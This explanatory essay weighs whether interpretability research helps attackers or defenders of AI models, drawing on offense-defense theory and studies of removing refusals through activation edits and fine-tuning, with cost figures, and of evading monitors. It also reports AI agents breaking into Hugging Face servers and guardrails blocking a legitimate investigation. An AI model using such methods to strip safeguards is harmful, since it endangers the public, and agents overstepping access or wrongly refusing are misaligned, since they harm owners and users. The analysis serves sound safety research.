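# Does interpretability research help attackers or defenders of AI models more?

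## Model internals, model weights and who can read them

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), contrasts this with research that looks only at a model's outputs, and says the aim is to find out what the model has learned and what causes its behaviour. Much of the motivation is safety, since a company that knows why its model gives harmful answers has a better chance of fixing the fault. But anyone else who can locate the fault may be able to exploit it, and it isn't obvious who gains more from the research. Much depends on who can look inside the model and what there is to see.

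### Weights, activations, features and probes

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and produces a probability for each word that might come next. Each layer combines the incoming numbers with stored numbers called weights, mostly by multiplying and adding. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments, and once it stops they stay the same whatever the user types. A large model has billions of weights. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, the American research organisation RAND (2024) put the storage for the most capable models in the terabytes. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

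Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes an input, so they change with every input. Nobody decides in advance what any of them should stand for. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that a person who looks inside a model sees "vast matrices of billions of numbers" that somehow carry out cognitive tasks.

A toy case shows how a researcher gets anything out of them. Suppose a model has a middle layer with only three activations. One user asks how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door, and the three numbers come out as (0.9, 0.2, 0.4). Another asks how the Romans built locks, and they come out as (0.1, 0.8, 0.6). The researcher collects a few hundred harmful and harmless questions, records the three numbers for each, and looks for a weighted sum that separates the two groups. Say the best one is

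score = 2 × (first number) − 1 × (second) + 0.5 × (third).

The burglar's question scores 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.8, and the historian's scores 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.3 = −0.3. With a cut-off at 1, the formula flags the first question and passes the second. This formula is a probe. Its three multipliers are separate from the model's weights, and the model runs just as well without it. In a real model, one layer has thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same and takes so little compute that a developer can run probes on live traffic as monitors.

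If the pattern the probe picks out (first number high, second low, third a little high) corresponds to harmful intent, it is a feature. Features usually spread over many activations. According to Amodei, the vast majority of single neurons, the units that produce the individual activations, were a jumble of unrelated words and concepts, and researchers made progress only with a technique called a sparse autoencoder, which searches for combinations of neurons with clearer meanings. Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so these features would be only a small part of what the model contains.

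A probe that works well shows that some information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues trace probes back to studies, mostly from 2016 to 2019, that tried to read grammatical categories or sentence length from a layer's activations, and they warn that researchers must still be careful about what they conclude from finding information there. A more direct test is to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In the toy model, adding half of the probe's pattern to the historian's activations turns them into (1.1, 0.3, 0.85) and raises the score to about 2.3. If the model now declines to discuss Roman locks, the pattern has some influence on its behaviour. Anthropic ran this kind of experiment when it amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.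 Refusal also depends heavily on a pattern of this kind.

### Access, training and refusal

Reading or changing a model's activations requires white-box access, meaning the ability to inspect its weights and internal states. Someone who types into a chat window, or whose software sends requests to the developer's servers, has black-box access and sees only inputs and outputs. Even at the company that trained the model, most people work without the full weights. RAND points out that most uses do not require flexible read access to the weights, so a developer can put them behind interfaces that resist copying. Interpretability researchers are presumably an exception, because their work involves inspecting the weights.

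Training begins with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous general collection. This stage accounts for much of a model's cost. RAND cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Post-training is shorter and teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. It adds these refusals without necessarily removing what the model learned earlier, so a model that declines to explain how to make a poison may still contain the explanation. Amodei writes that it is very difficult to reliably keep models from knowing dangerous things or from divulging them.

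A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what post-training taught it to refuse. Amodei says that a huge number of jailbreaks are possible and that the only way to find one is by trial and error. He hopes that developers who could look inside a model might be able to block all of them systematically. But a systematic way of finding jailbreaks would also be very useful to attackers. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, lists how far interpretability helps with defence among the field's open research problems.

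### How an attacker comes to hold the weights

The easy way to read a model's weights is to download them. Some developers publish their weights, and users run these "open-weight" models on their own hardware. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, while others let you take it home and do whatever you want with it. Cappos says the safeguards are "effectively meaningless" in the second case.

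Most people who download weights have no bad intentions, and some are defenders. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate, because the guardrails on the leading closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack. That same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that open weights let people find and repair vulnerabilities. Releasing weights gives everyone white-box access at once, but usually not to the very best model. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi K3, says that its model still trails the top systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it beats some closed models on particular tasks.

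If a developer keeps a model's weights private, an attacker has to steal them or get them from someone who did. RAND's study reasonably excludes released models, because guarding particular copies of a model is pointless once anyone can download it.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

As of November 2026, there seems to be no public confirmation that an intruder has broken into a leading developer and taken the weights of a frontier model, meaning one at least as capable as the best of its time. The nearest cases are leaks. In 2024, RAND counted one case in which a leading model's weights had permanently leaked, or two if a more debatable case is included. The press reports RAND cites concern a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that leak.

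Alexandra Alper reported for Reuters in the autumn of 2026 that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights are known (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). She was covering letters in which Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. His request suggests that the companies don't routinely publish this information, so their silence is only weak evidence that nothing has happened.

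News reports often mention weight theft alongside two other practices that don't give the thief the original model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of "distilling" their models, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The new model copies some of the existing model's behaviour but has different weights. Criminals also steal access to models. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes incidents in which intruders gained black-box access by hijacking companies' paid accounts with model providers, running up charges that in some cases passed $100,000 in a day.

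Two breaches at Fireworks AI, a firm that runs models for other companies, may have exposed model weights. Fireworks confirmed in November 2026 that an intrusion discovered in early October had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A second intrusion followed on October 24. The Russian business outlet Inc. Russia lists model weights among the data that the company said was compromised, though the English-language accounts are less specific. The models belonged to Fireworks' customers, and at least one customer, the software company Notion, used Fireworks to serve open-weight models, whose original weights anyone could already download. The case shows that ordinary criminals can reach places where models are stored, since Greig reports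 that investigators traced the first breach to a well-known group that was after money.

A RAND study identified 38 ways an attacker could get a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. RAND estimated how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals seeking money to highly resourced state operations. The estimates are rough averages of expert opinion because there are so few thefts to count. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists, and they sometimes disagreed a good deal.

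The study also defines five security levels for developers. The speaker in *Security*, a later talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, explains each level by the attacker it should keep out. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 should stop a state that has made the developer a priority target. The speaker guessed that most frontier developers were just finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, but admitted that no company states this publicly. If the guess is roughly right, a determined state could probably steal a frontier model's weights, and a capable criminal group or a disloyal employee might manage it too. It therefore seems reasonable to plan for theft even without a confirmed case.

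### What the attacker wants them for

An attacker who holds a model's weights may want to use the model on their own machines, without the developer's filters or monitoring. When Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned the accounts, reported them and strengthened its safeguards. None of these steps would have affected a copy on a private server. RAND calls abuse of a model "eminently feasible" once the attacker has the weights. The attacker also needs the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model's refusals are not much of an obstacle, because anyone who can alter the weights can remove them. Interpretability may make the removal easier or less damaging to the model's other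 abilities. But the developer cannot repair the attacker's copy, however well it understands the model.

The other aim is to attack the deployed system, the model as the developer currently serves it. The attacker can practice on the held copy, studying it in private and making as many attempts as the hardware allows, and then send the developer's service only the inputs that worked. An attacker who already has an unguarded copy may still want to attack the deployed system because it may be newer and more capable, and it may have access to tools or other people's data that the copy lacks.

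This second kind of attack works only if inputs found on the copy also work on the deployed system, a property known as transfer. A stolen copy starts as an exact duplicate of some version of the developer's model, whereas an openly released model may be only loosely related to the target. The developer can respond by retraining the model, adding filters, or monitoring its activations, so what the attacker learned from the copy may no longer hold for the target.

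### Two meanings of "dual-use"

People call interpretability research dual-use, meaning that it serves harmful ends as well as good ones, because of two different worries.

Interpretability may be dual-use in the sense that understanding models could help companies build more powerful ones, and so speed up AI progress. It would do this if it contributed to better algorithms. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's study of model weights, notes that from 2012 to 2023 improved algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. The paper adds that access to the weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them, so a thief might learn something about building models as well as about breaking one. Amodei says that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability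 into a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need an explanation for each decision.

The other worry is that interpretability will help people attack existing models. Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation as a risk of the field, separate from false confidence in a partial explanation. A finding can raise one worry without the other. Knowing which part of a model produces its refusals could save an attacker a lot of work without making any model more capable, while a trick that halves the cost of training may be useless to someone looking for a jailbreak. Even a good argument that interpretability does little to advance AI capabilities therefore does not address the worry about attacks, which is the one that bears on the balance between attackers and defenders.

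## What it means for knowledge to favour offense or defense

The term "offense-defense balance" comes from the study of war, where it refers to how hard it is to take territory compared with holding it. In the First World War, defensive positions were so strong that Britain and France had great trouble pushing the German army out of France. When attacking is easier, a government that wants no new land may still strike first because it expects to do worse by waiting.

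Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the amount an attacker must spend on forces to take territory, divided by the amount the defender has spent on forces to hold it. If the defender has spent $100 million and the attacker would need $300 million to break through, the ratio is 3, which favours the defender. They were replying to critics who said that the balance has no agreed definition and can't be measured.

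In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) apply the idea, first used of armies, to a single item of knowledge. They ask whether publishing a piece of research gives more help to people who want to misuse a technology or to people who want to prevent the misuse. The answer varies from field to field. They object that the AI debate had taken both its concepts and its conclusions from an older debate about disclosing software flaws. Disclosure often does favour defenders in that case, but they argue that no one can assume the same for AI research.

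*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) applies the term more broadly, to the effect of whole AI systems on society. It compares, for instance, how easily people can produce disinformation with AI and how easily others can detect it. Shevlane and Dafoe's narrower sense is more relevant to interpretability research, because an AI system could greatly help criminals while a particular finding about its internals was useful mainly to the company repairing it.

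### Why secrecy works for armies and often fails for software

Legal scholars and political scientists had already worked on a version of the problem. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, started from two slogans that seem to contradict each other: "there is no security through obscurity," from computer security experts, and "loose lips sink ships," from wartime.

Swire resolves the disagreement by considering separately how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. If attackers learn little and defenders learn a lot, the open-source programmers are right and the information should be public. If the reverse is true, the generals are right and it should stay secret. Disclosure may also help both sides a good deal, which Swire calls the information-sharing case, or hardly help either, as with facts already in the public domain. Showing that attackers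 could use a result is therefore not enough, because the decision also depends on how much the result helps defenders.

Swire also explains why secrecy tends to protect a military base better than a computer program. A hidden defense works best against the first attack. If attackers can probe it easily and repeatedly, they learn from each attempt, and the secret soon offers little protection. Attackers can probe firewalls and mass-market software in this way.

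Attackers can test an AI model repeatedly, especially if they have their own copy to practice on. Keeping a weakness secret therefore probably delays them less once the weights are available. It may still delay them somewhat, because a flaw that is obvious from the activations could be very hard to find by trying random inputs.

### What decides who gains from a result

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework breaks Swire's two quantities into parts. To see how these parts work, suppose a researcher studies the activations of a widely used model and discovers that its refusals depend on a few features, none of which responds to a certain family of harmful requests. The researcher could publish the finding, keep it quiet, or tell the developer.

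The effect of publication depends first on what each side would have known without it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. If criminals have been exploiting a security gap for months, they learn nothing new from a paper about it, and a developer that has already found the gap doesn't need the paper either. People who argue about dangerous research easily forget to consider what each side already knows. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) reports a survey of 186 American homeland security officials. One state official complained about colleagues who worry about giving terrorists ideas, as though terrorists couldn't think of them on their own.

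Attackers and defenders also benefit from a result only to the extent that they can understand and apply it, which depends on their skill and on how much the researcher discloses. Someone who learns only that a model's refusals have gaps gains little unless they can already search for those gaps, but many more people can use a paper that comes with working code.

Together, these two considerations suggest that the attackers who gain most are those capable enough to apply a result but who would not have discovered it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". An amateur who can barely run a downloaded model falls below the zone because they could not understand the paper on refusal features. A state with its own interpretability laboratory may be above it, since its researchers would have found the weakness anyway. A criminal group that can hire one competent machine-learning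 engineer falls roughly within it.

How many attackers a published result helps probably depends on how they got the weights. States are the attackers most likely to steal a well-guarded frontier model, and also the most likely to make the discovery themselves, so publication may add little to what they can do. But anyone can download an open-weight model, including many people without a research team, and publication could make a large difference to them.

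The largest developers may be the defenders who need published research least. A leading developer with a large interpretability team may well have already found a given weakness in its model's refusals. A small company that serves an adapted version of someone else's model probably hasn't, but it might be able to apply a published fix.

The remaining factors concern what defenders can do with the knowledge. One is how many more people start looking for a solution. Shapiro and Siegel give the example of US-VISIT, the American programme that checks visitors' fingerprints against those of known terrorists. Two outside researchers, Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja, used performance figures for fingerprint readers that a government agency had published on its website. They found that terrorists could defeat the system by presenting poor-quality prints, and that asking people with poor prints for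 more fingers would largely solve the problem, even if the terrorists knew exactly how the system worked. The programme's managers had never considered this kind of evasion, so they would not have known to ask an outside expert about it. Before the fix, the same figures could also have helped a terrorist evade the system.

A solution also has to exist. Thousands of people may work on a flaw and find only a partial remedy. A good solution then has to reach the systems at risk, at a cost their owners are willing to pay. Shevlane and Dafoe rightly treat the existence of a solution and its spread as separate factors, because a field can do well on one and badly on the other.

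### Software, locks, viruses and bombs

Publishing knowledge of flaws in ordinary software usually favours defense, for reasons that Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) summarise in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Attackers can often find software vulnerabilities without help, so publication adds little to what they know. Programmers can write a patch fairly easily, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. However, Seger and colleagues add that people who build on open-source software fail to install patches more often than not.

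Locks are harder to fix than software because no one can send them an update. In 2003, the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a method by which a tenant with an ordinary key could work out the master key that opens every door in the building. Some lock designs resist this, but each building's owner has to hear about the problem and pay to replace the locks, and many will do neither. Meanwhile, the method still works on every building that has kept its vulnerable locks. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a solution exists and the difficulty lies in spreading it.

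With pathogens, finding the solution is also slow. Research on what makes a virus spread more easily can help public health agencies watch for dangerous strains and help others design vaccines, but it can also help someone who wants to make the virus worse. A vaccine takes a long time to develop and test, and then many people have to receive it. Whether publication helps on balance depends a lot on whether an attacker with a laboratory would have made the same discovery without it.

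Knowledge of nuclear engineering heavily favours offense. Knowing how to build a more efficient bomb does very little to protect the people it might be dropped on, since no cheap modification makes a city safe from it. Governments have therefore kept weapon designs secret and controlled the materials.

The contrast between locks and software is perhaps the most useful one for AI. People design both and can make a better version when one has a flaw, but the two differ in who controls the copies already in use.

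### Where a flaw in a trained model falls

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively expected AI research to favour defenders less than software security research does, in large part because the misuse of AI often exploits weaknesses in social systems. For example, a program that writes convincing fake messages from a relative in trouble works because people trust their relatives and banks let them send money quickly. Better detection software may help a little, but no one can patch people's trust the way they patch software. A society can adapt through new habits, laws and institutions, but that takes years.

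A gap in a model's refusals, by contrast, is a flaw in something that one company made and can change. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish flaws that engineers can fix in the technology from flaws in the society around it, so their main reason for pessimism does not carry over directly. They thought AI researchers had accepted the comparison with software too readily, but it fits refusal gaps better than it fit the research they had in mind.

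The comparison with software is still imperfect. A programmer who finds a bug can usually identify the faulty lines and rewrite them, but billions of weights jointly produce a model's behaviour. Seger and colleagues, who apply Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to the release of AI models, give several reasons why fixes tend to be incomplete. Developers understand little of how advanced models work internally, so they may be unable to find the source of a failure. A language model's outputs are partly random, which makes it hard to eliminate every bad one. Models also have trouble distinguishing legitimate instructions from malicious ones hidden in a document.

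The first of those reasons is an argument *for* interpretability research. A result could help attackers today and still make later flaws more likely to be fixable, so it would be a mistake to treat the difficulty of fixing models as constant.

When a developer fixes a deployed system, every user gets the change at once without installing anything, which is an advantage over ordinary software. The fix does not reach copies of the model that other people hold. Seger and colleagues make this point about open releases, which have no "undo" function, and it applies equally to stolen models.

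Even honest users of an open-weight model may decline a safety update, because it often removes something the model could do, whereas a software update normally protects the person who installs it. Seger and colleagues give the example of people who make nude art with an image generator, who have a reason to keep the old version if the new one refuses. Malicious users have a stronger reason. A weakness in a released model can therefore last as long as anyone finds it useful, even if the developer has a good fix.

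Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that open-sourcing AI tends to favour offense more than open-sourcing software does. They were considering the release of models, which gives attackers the weights. Publishing an interpretability result is a smaller step, since someone who reads the paper on refusal features learns something about the model but still needs access to it. The argument about incomplete fixes applies in both cases, but the argument about lost control applies only to copies already released.

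### Putting numbers on it

A simple formula shows how the factors combine. It is an illustration made up for the purpose, not something that Shevlane and Dafoe propose, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose that a flaw in a model gives some probability of a serious attack over the next year. Publishing the flaw changes that probability by

change = (1 − cA) × uA − (1 − cD) × f × r × d.

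The first half is what attackers gain. cA is the chance that they would have the knowledge anyway, so 1 − cA is the chance that they learn something new from publication. uA is how much that new knowledge raises the probability of an attack. The second half is what defenders gain. cD is the chance that they would have the knowledge anyway, f is the chance that a fix exists, r is the share of copies that get the fix, and d is how much the fix lowers the probability of an attack once a copy has it. A positive result means that publication makes an attack more likely.

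Suppose there is a 30% chance that attackers already know about the flaw (cA = 0.3), and that learning of it would raise the probability of an attack by 10 percentage points (uA = 0.10). The attackers' half is then 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.070. If cD is 0.6, f is 0.5, r is 0.9 and d is 0.2, the defenders' half is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036. Publishing does harm in this case because it raises the probability of an attack by 0.070 − 0.036 = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points.

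Now suppose that the attackers almost certainly know already, with cA at 0.9, and everything else stays the same. The attackers' half shrinks to 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.010, while the defenders' half is still 0.036, so publishing now lowers the probability of an attack by 2.6 percentage points. With these numbers, publishing lowers that probability whenever cA is above 0.64. Two people who agree on everything else could therefore reasonably disagree about publication because one puts cA at 0.5 and the other at 0.8.

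| Case | Attackers' half | Defenders' half | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, cA = 0.3 | 0.070 | 0.036 | +0.034 |
| Published, cA = 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.036 | −0.026 |
| Published, held copies only, cA = 0.3 | 0.070 | 0 | +0.070 |
| Private notice to the developer | 0 | 0.036 | −0.036 |

For held copies, r is zero because no fix reaches them, so the defenders' half is zero too, however good the fix is. Publishing can then never lower the probability of an attack that uses the held copy alone. At best, it leaves that probability unchanged, if attackers already knew everything published or can't use what they learned. For example, an attacker who can retrain the refusals away gains nothing from learning where they fail, so uA is also close to zero.

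For an attack on the deployed system, r may instead be close to 1, even if the attacker prepared the attack on a copy they hold. The hard part is whether the fix also defeats what the attacker learned from the old weights.

Under private notice, the researcher tells only the developer, so attackers gain nothing unless the result leaks. With the numbers above, private notice is better than publication whatever cA is, but its advantage falls from 7 percentage points when cA is 0.3 to 1 point when cA is 0.9. If attackers nearly always know a result already, keeping it private achieves little, and a modest benefit from openness would outweigh it.

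### What the formula leaves out

Openness may well have such a benefit, because publication can bring in outside researchers who find a solution that the developer would have missed, as happened with the fingerprint system. The formula leaves this out by treating f as fixed. If outside researchers raise f from 0.5 to 0.8, the defenders' half rises from 0.036 to about 0.058. Publication then lowers the probability of an attack by about 4.8 percentage points when cA is 0.9, compared with 3.6 for private notice. When cA is 0.3, publication still raises the probability, but only by about 1.2 points.

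A developer that learns of a flaw in private may also do nothing about it. Shapiro and Siegel point out that the owner of a target usually bears only part of the cost of an attack, and so spends less on protection than would be best for everyone. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its description of the attackers that nuclear plant guards must be able to defeat. It left out certain weapons listed as threats in intelligence assessments, because the industry thought them too expensive to defend against. Electricity companies knew that some of their transformers would take months to replace, but Shapiro and Siegel say the industry got serious about stockpiling spares only after many published articles drew attention to the problem.

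A developer that sells access to a model is in a similar position. If someone uses the model to hurt a third party, the developer may face embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, but the third party suffers more. Suppose the developer is half as likely to find a fix without public pressure. Private notice then lowers the probability of an attack by only 1.8 percentage points, and publication is the better choice when cA is 0.9. This supports giving the developer a deadline, a common practice in software security, more than it supports publishing at once.

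The formula can also overstate the harm from publication, because it assumes that attackers keep everything they learned even after the developer repairs the flaw. If the repair arrives before they act and works against them too, the attackers' half should shrink by the share of cases that the repair covers, f × r, which is 0.45 in the example. With cA at 0.3, the attackers' half falls from 0.070 to about 0.039, and the harm from publication almost disappears. If attackers move faster than the developer, the original figure is closer to the truth. The result therefore depends a good deal on timing, which the formula does not include.

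Private notice also requires the researcher to know whom to notify. Shapiro and Siegel distinguish target-specific information, which reveals a known weakness in a particular place, from general information, which people can analyse to find undiscovered weaknesses. A gap in one company's refusals is target-specific, so the researcher can write to that company, but a new technique for finding such gaps in any model is general. Dozens of developers might need it, along with academics who would improve it, and it would be hard to tell them all without telling some attackers.

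Shapiro and Siegel conclude that a government should often release general information when the wider society can make better use of it than terrorists can. They derive this from a theoretical model that assumes the government has the public's interests at heart, rather than from evidence of how openness has worked in practice. Still, the condition seems sensible to apply to interpretability methods. It would favour publishing a method if most people able to use it were working on defense and their findings led to repairs.

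Whether flaws get repaired matters even more when many people use a method over several years. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe study what happens as both sides invest more in a conflict. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software vulnerabilities, increases in investment favour offense when investment is low and defense when it is high.

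As an illustration, suppose that each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p, and that the developer repairs every flaw it finds. An attacker can use a flaw only if they find it and the developer doesn't, which has probability p × (1 − p). That is 9% when p is 0.1, 25% when p is 0.5, and 9% again when p is 0.9. In this example, search methods that raise p for both sides help attackers until p reaches 0.5, because the developer still misses most of the flaws that attackers find. Beyond that point, further improvements help the developer, because it finds and repairs most of those flaws.

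If the developer can repair only half of the flaws it finds, the attacker's share becomes p × (1 − p/2). This is about 10% when p is 0.1, 38% when p is 0.5 and 50% when p is 0.9. The share keeps rising with p, so more searching helps the attacker until both sides know every flaw in the model.

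## What reading internals adds for an attacker who has the weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can run it, train it further, and try as many inputs as their hardware allows, all without understanding how it works. Interpretability adds to the danger only if it lets them do something new or makes these things cheaper or easier.

How much room there is for a gain depends on what the attacker wants.

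| Attacker's aim | What it takes | What the weights alone allow | What interpretability could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse the held copy | A copy that no longer refuses | Further training that removes the refusals | A cheaper or easier way to remove them, perhaps with less damage to the model |
| Find inputs that work on the deployed system | Inputs that defeat the copy's refusals and still work on the target | Private trial and error, with the weights as a guide | A better idea of where to search |
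| Learn what the developer's monitors look for | Knowledge of probes and filters that the developer keeps separately | Little, because the monitors aren't part of the weights | A guess at which features a monitor reads |

On the third aim, Barez and colleagues warn that attackers who know which features a monitor reads may be able to avoid triggering it, though they offer this only as a hypothetical example. Far more research addresses the first aim, because anyone can download an open model and test what happens to its refusals.

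### Refusal and the single direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, the largest with 72 billion weights. In each one, refusal depended on a single direction in the activations.

A direction is a pattern across the activations, like the one the probe picked out in the toy model. A real layer has room for a great many of them. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depended mostly on a single direction, rather than on separate ones for topics such as weapons and fraud, with a few more as backup.

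The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers erased the pattern from the activations, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. When the researchers added the pattern to harmless requests, the models refused those too. One model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that it couldn't help because yoga might be dangerous.

The pattern's meaning is less clear. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction because of its effect, but they admit that it may represent something closer to "harm" or "danger." Later researchers have found more than one direction involved. Researchers in one study found a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, but these directions differed mainly in their effect on how the model refused and had nearly the same effect on whether it refused.

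For an attacker, the important result was that the change could be made permanent in a copy's weights. The team estimated that this cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights. The edit worked less well on some models. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited version of Meta's Llama-2 70B complied 4% of the time with its default standing instructions, which contain explicit safety guidelines, and 63% of the time without them. An attacker who has the weights can leave those instructions out.

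### The same edit on a model four times larger

Open models have grown since 2024, and many now use a "mixture of experts" design, in which much of each layer consists of many parallel parts and the model uses only a few of them for any given token. Nobody knew whether one direction would still account for refusal in such a model. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) repeated the experiment in September 2026 on GLM-5.3-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Z.ai with 320 billion weights and 288 of these parallel parts per layer.

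Removing a specific direction from the model, without any training, cut refusals by 41 to 89 percentage points, depending on which of seven sets of harmful prompts the researchers used. Removing a random direction instead did not change refusals, so the drop was not just the result of damaging the model.

The percentages are the share of replies that a second AI model judged to be refusals, before and after the edit. In the set with the largest fall, that share went from 97% to 8%.

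The lower figure of 41 points is a little misleading because it comes from a set of sensitive questions where the unedited model refused only 51%. After the edit it refused 10%, so about four-fifths of the refusals had gone. The edit removed the smallest share of refusals on a different set, where they fell from 100% to 48%. Across all seven sets, the model refused 701 of 799 prompts before the edit and 157 afterwards.

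Fewer refusals also don't necessarily mean more harmful help. If the edited model gives a vague or wrong answer to a question about making a poison, the judge still counts one fewer refusal. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored compliance and harmfulness separately in small models trained on an ordinary instruction-following dataset. The models generally complied more often than they gave harmful answers, because an answer can be safe without being a refusal. In the smallest model, harmfulness often fell while compliance rose.

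Still, the edited GLM model doesn't seem to have become less competent. Its scores on four tests of knowledge and mathematics moved by no more than one point, though the samples were small and a drop of up to 3.7 points on one general-knowledge test remains possible. The edited model probably retains any dangerous knowledge the original had.

### Refusals that survived

Some refusals survived every edit that Shi and colleagues tried. On one set of prompts, the edited model still refused 62% of requests about violence, 50% of those about sexual content and 48% of those about hate and harassment, compared with 15% of those about illegal goods. The researchers then built twelve more edits using only prompts from the first three categories, which reduced refusals in those categories from 99% to between 20% and 47%. The paper does not establish why the remaining refusals persist.

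The surviving refusals are good news for developers, though perhaps less than they first appear, because most of them don't matter for the worst kinds of misuse. In another set of requests, the edited model refused none of 31 about cybercrime and only 3 of 19 about chemical and biological topics. These samples are tiny, but they don't suggest that the model kept its refusals for the most dangerous requests. The experiments also covered only one kind of edit, and a refusal that survives it might disappear after a few hours of further training.

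In the same study, Shi and colleagues found that applying the edit as people usually do on older models reduced refusal by only 6.6 points on a separate group of prompts, compared with 77.6 when they adapted it to the new design. There was no sign that the usual method had failed. Applying the 2024 finding to the newer model therefore required working out how that model differed. This makes understanding more valuable to an attacker with an unfamiliar model, but someone who merely copies an old method may gain very little.

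These results come from one model, in a preprint by company researchers, and no human checked the judge's verdicts. The same figures may not hold for a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. But the study rules out the reassuring possibility that the single direction is a quirk of small models.

### Why not just retrain the model?

Attackers arguably don't need interpretability to remove refusals, because they can fine-tune the model instead. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on a small number of new examples, in this case examples of compliance. It doesn't require knowing where refusal is represented in the activations.

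An attacker who has the weights can remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning, which doesn't require reading its internals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a policy paper on access to AI models, reports that researchers did this to Llama-2 70B for under $200 of computing. Others needed only about a hundred examples to fine-tune away safety training. Another team removed a closed model's protections without holding the weights, by using the fine-tuning service its developer offered to customers.

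The edit lowers the computing cost from under $200 to under $5. That is a large relative saving, but $200 is unlikely to deter a serious attacker, especially one who has already stolen a frontier model. Both costs would be higher for a bigger model, and the gap might widen because training usually takes more memory than running a model. Even so, both methods cost far less than training a model from scratch.

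Fine-tuning may also be more thorough. Shi and colleagues report that the $200 version left Llama-2 70B refusing roughly 1% of the time, while the edited version of the same model complied with at most 63% of harmful requests. The true gap is probably smaller than it looks, because a reply can fail to comply without being a refusal. Still, these results give an attacker who wants to remove all refusals little reason to prefer the edit.

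*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest evidence that retraining works. It tested nine ways of tampering with 21 open models, most of them fairly small, and kept only results in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. It rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. The most effective attack on each model brought its score above 0.74, including for five models that other researchers had specially trained to resist attack.

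Eight of the nine methods were forms of fine-tuning, and the most severe was usually one of these eight. The study didn't test the refusal edit, so it can't show whether that edit or fine-tuning does more harm on the same model. It does show that an attacker who knows no interpretability research can already get most of what they want from the models tested.

This conclusion depends on fine-tuning staying easy. If developers found a way to make refusals survive further training, using knowledge of the internals might become the attacker's best remaining method, and it would add more than it does now. The results for the five specially trained models suggest that developers cannot do this yet.

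### Does the edit do less damage?

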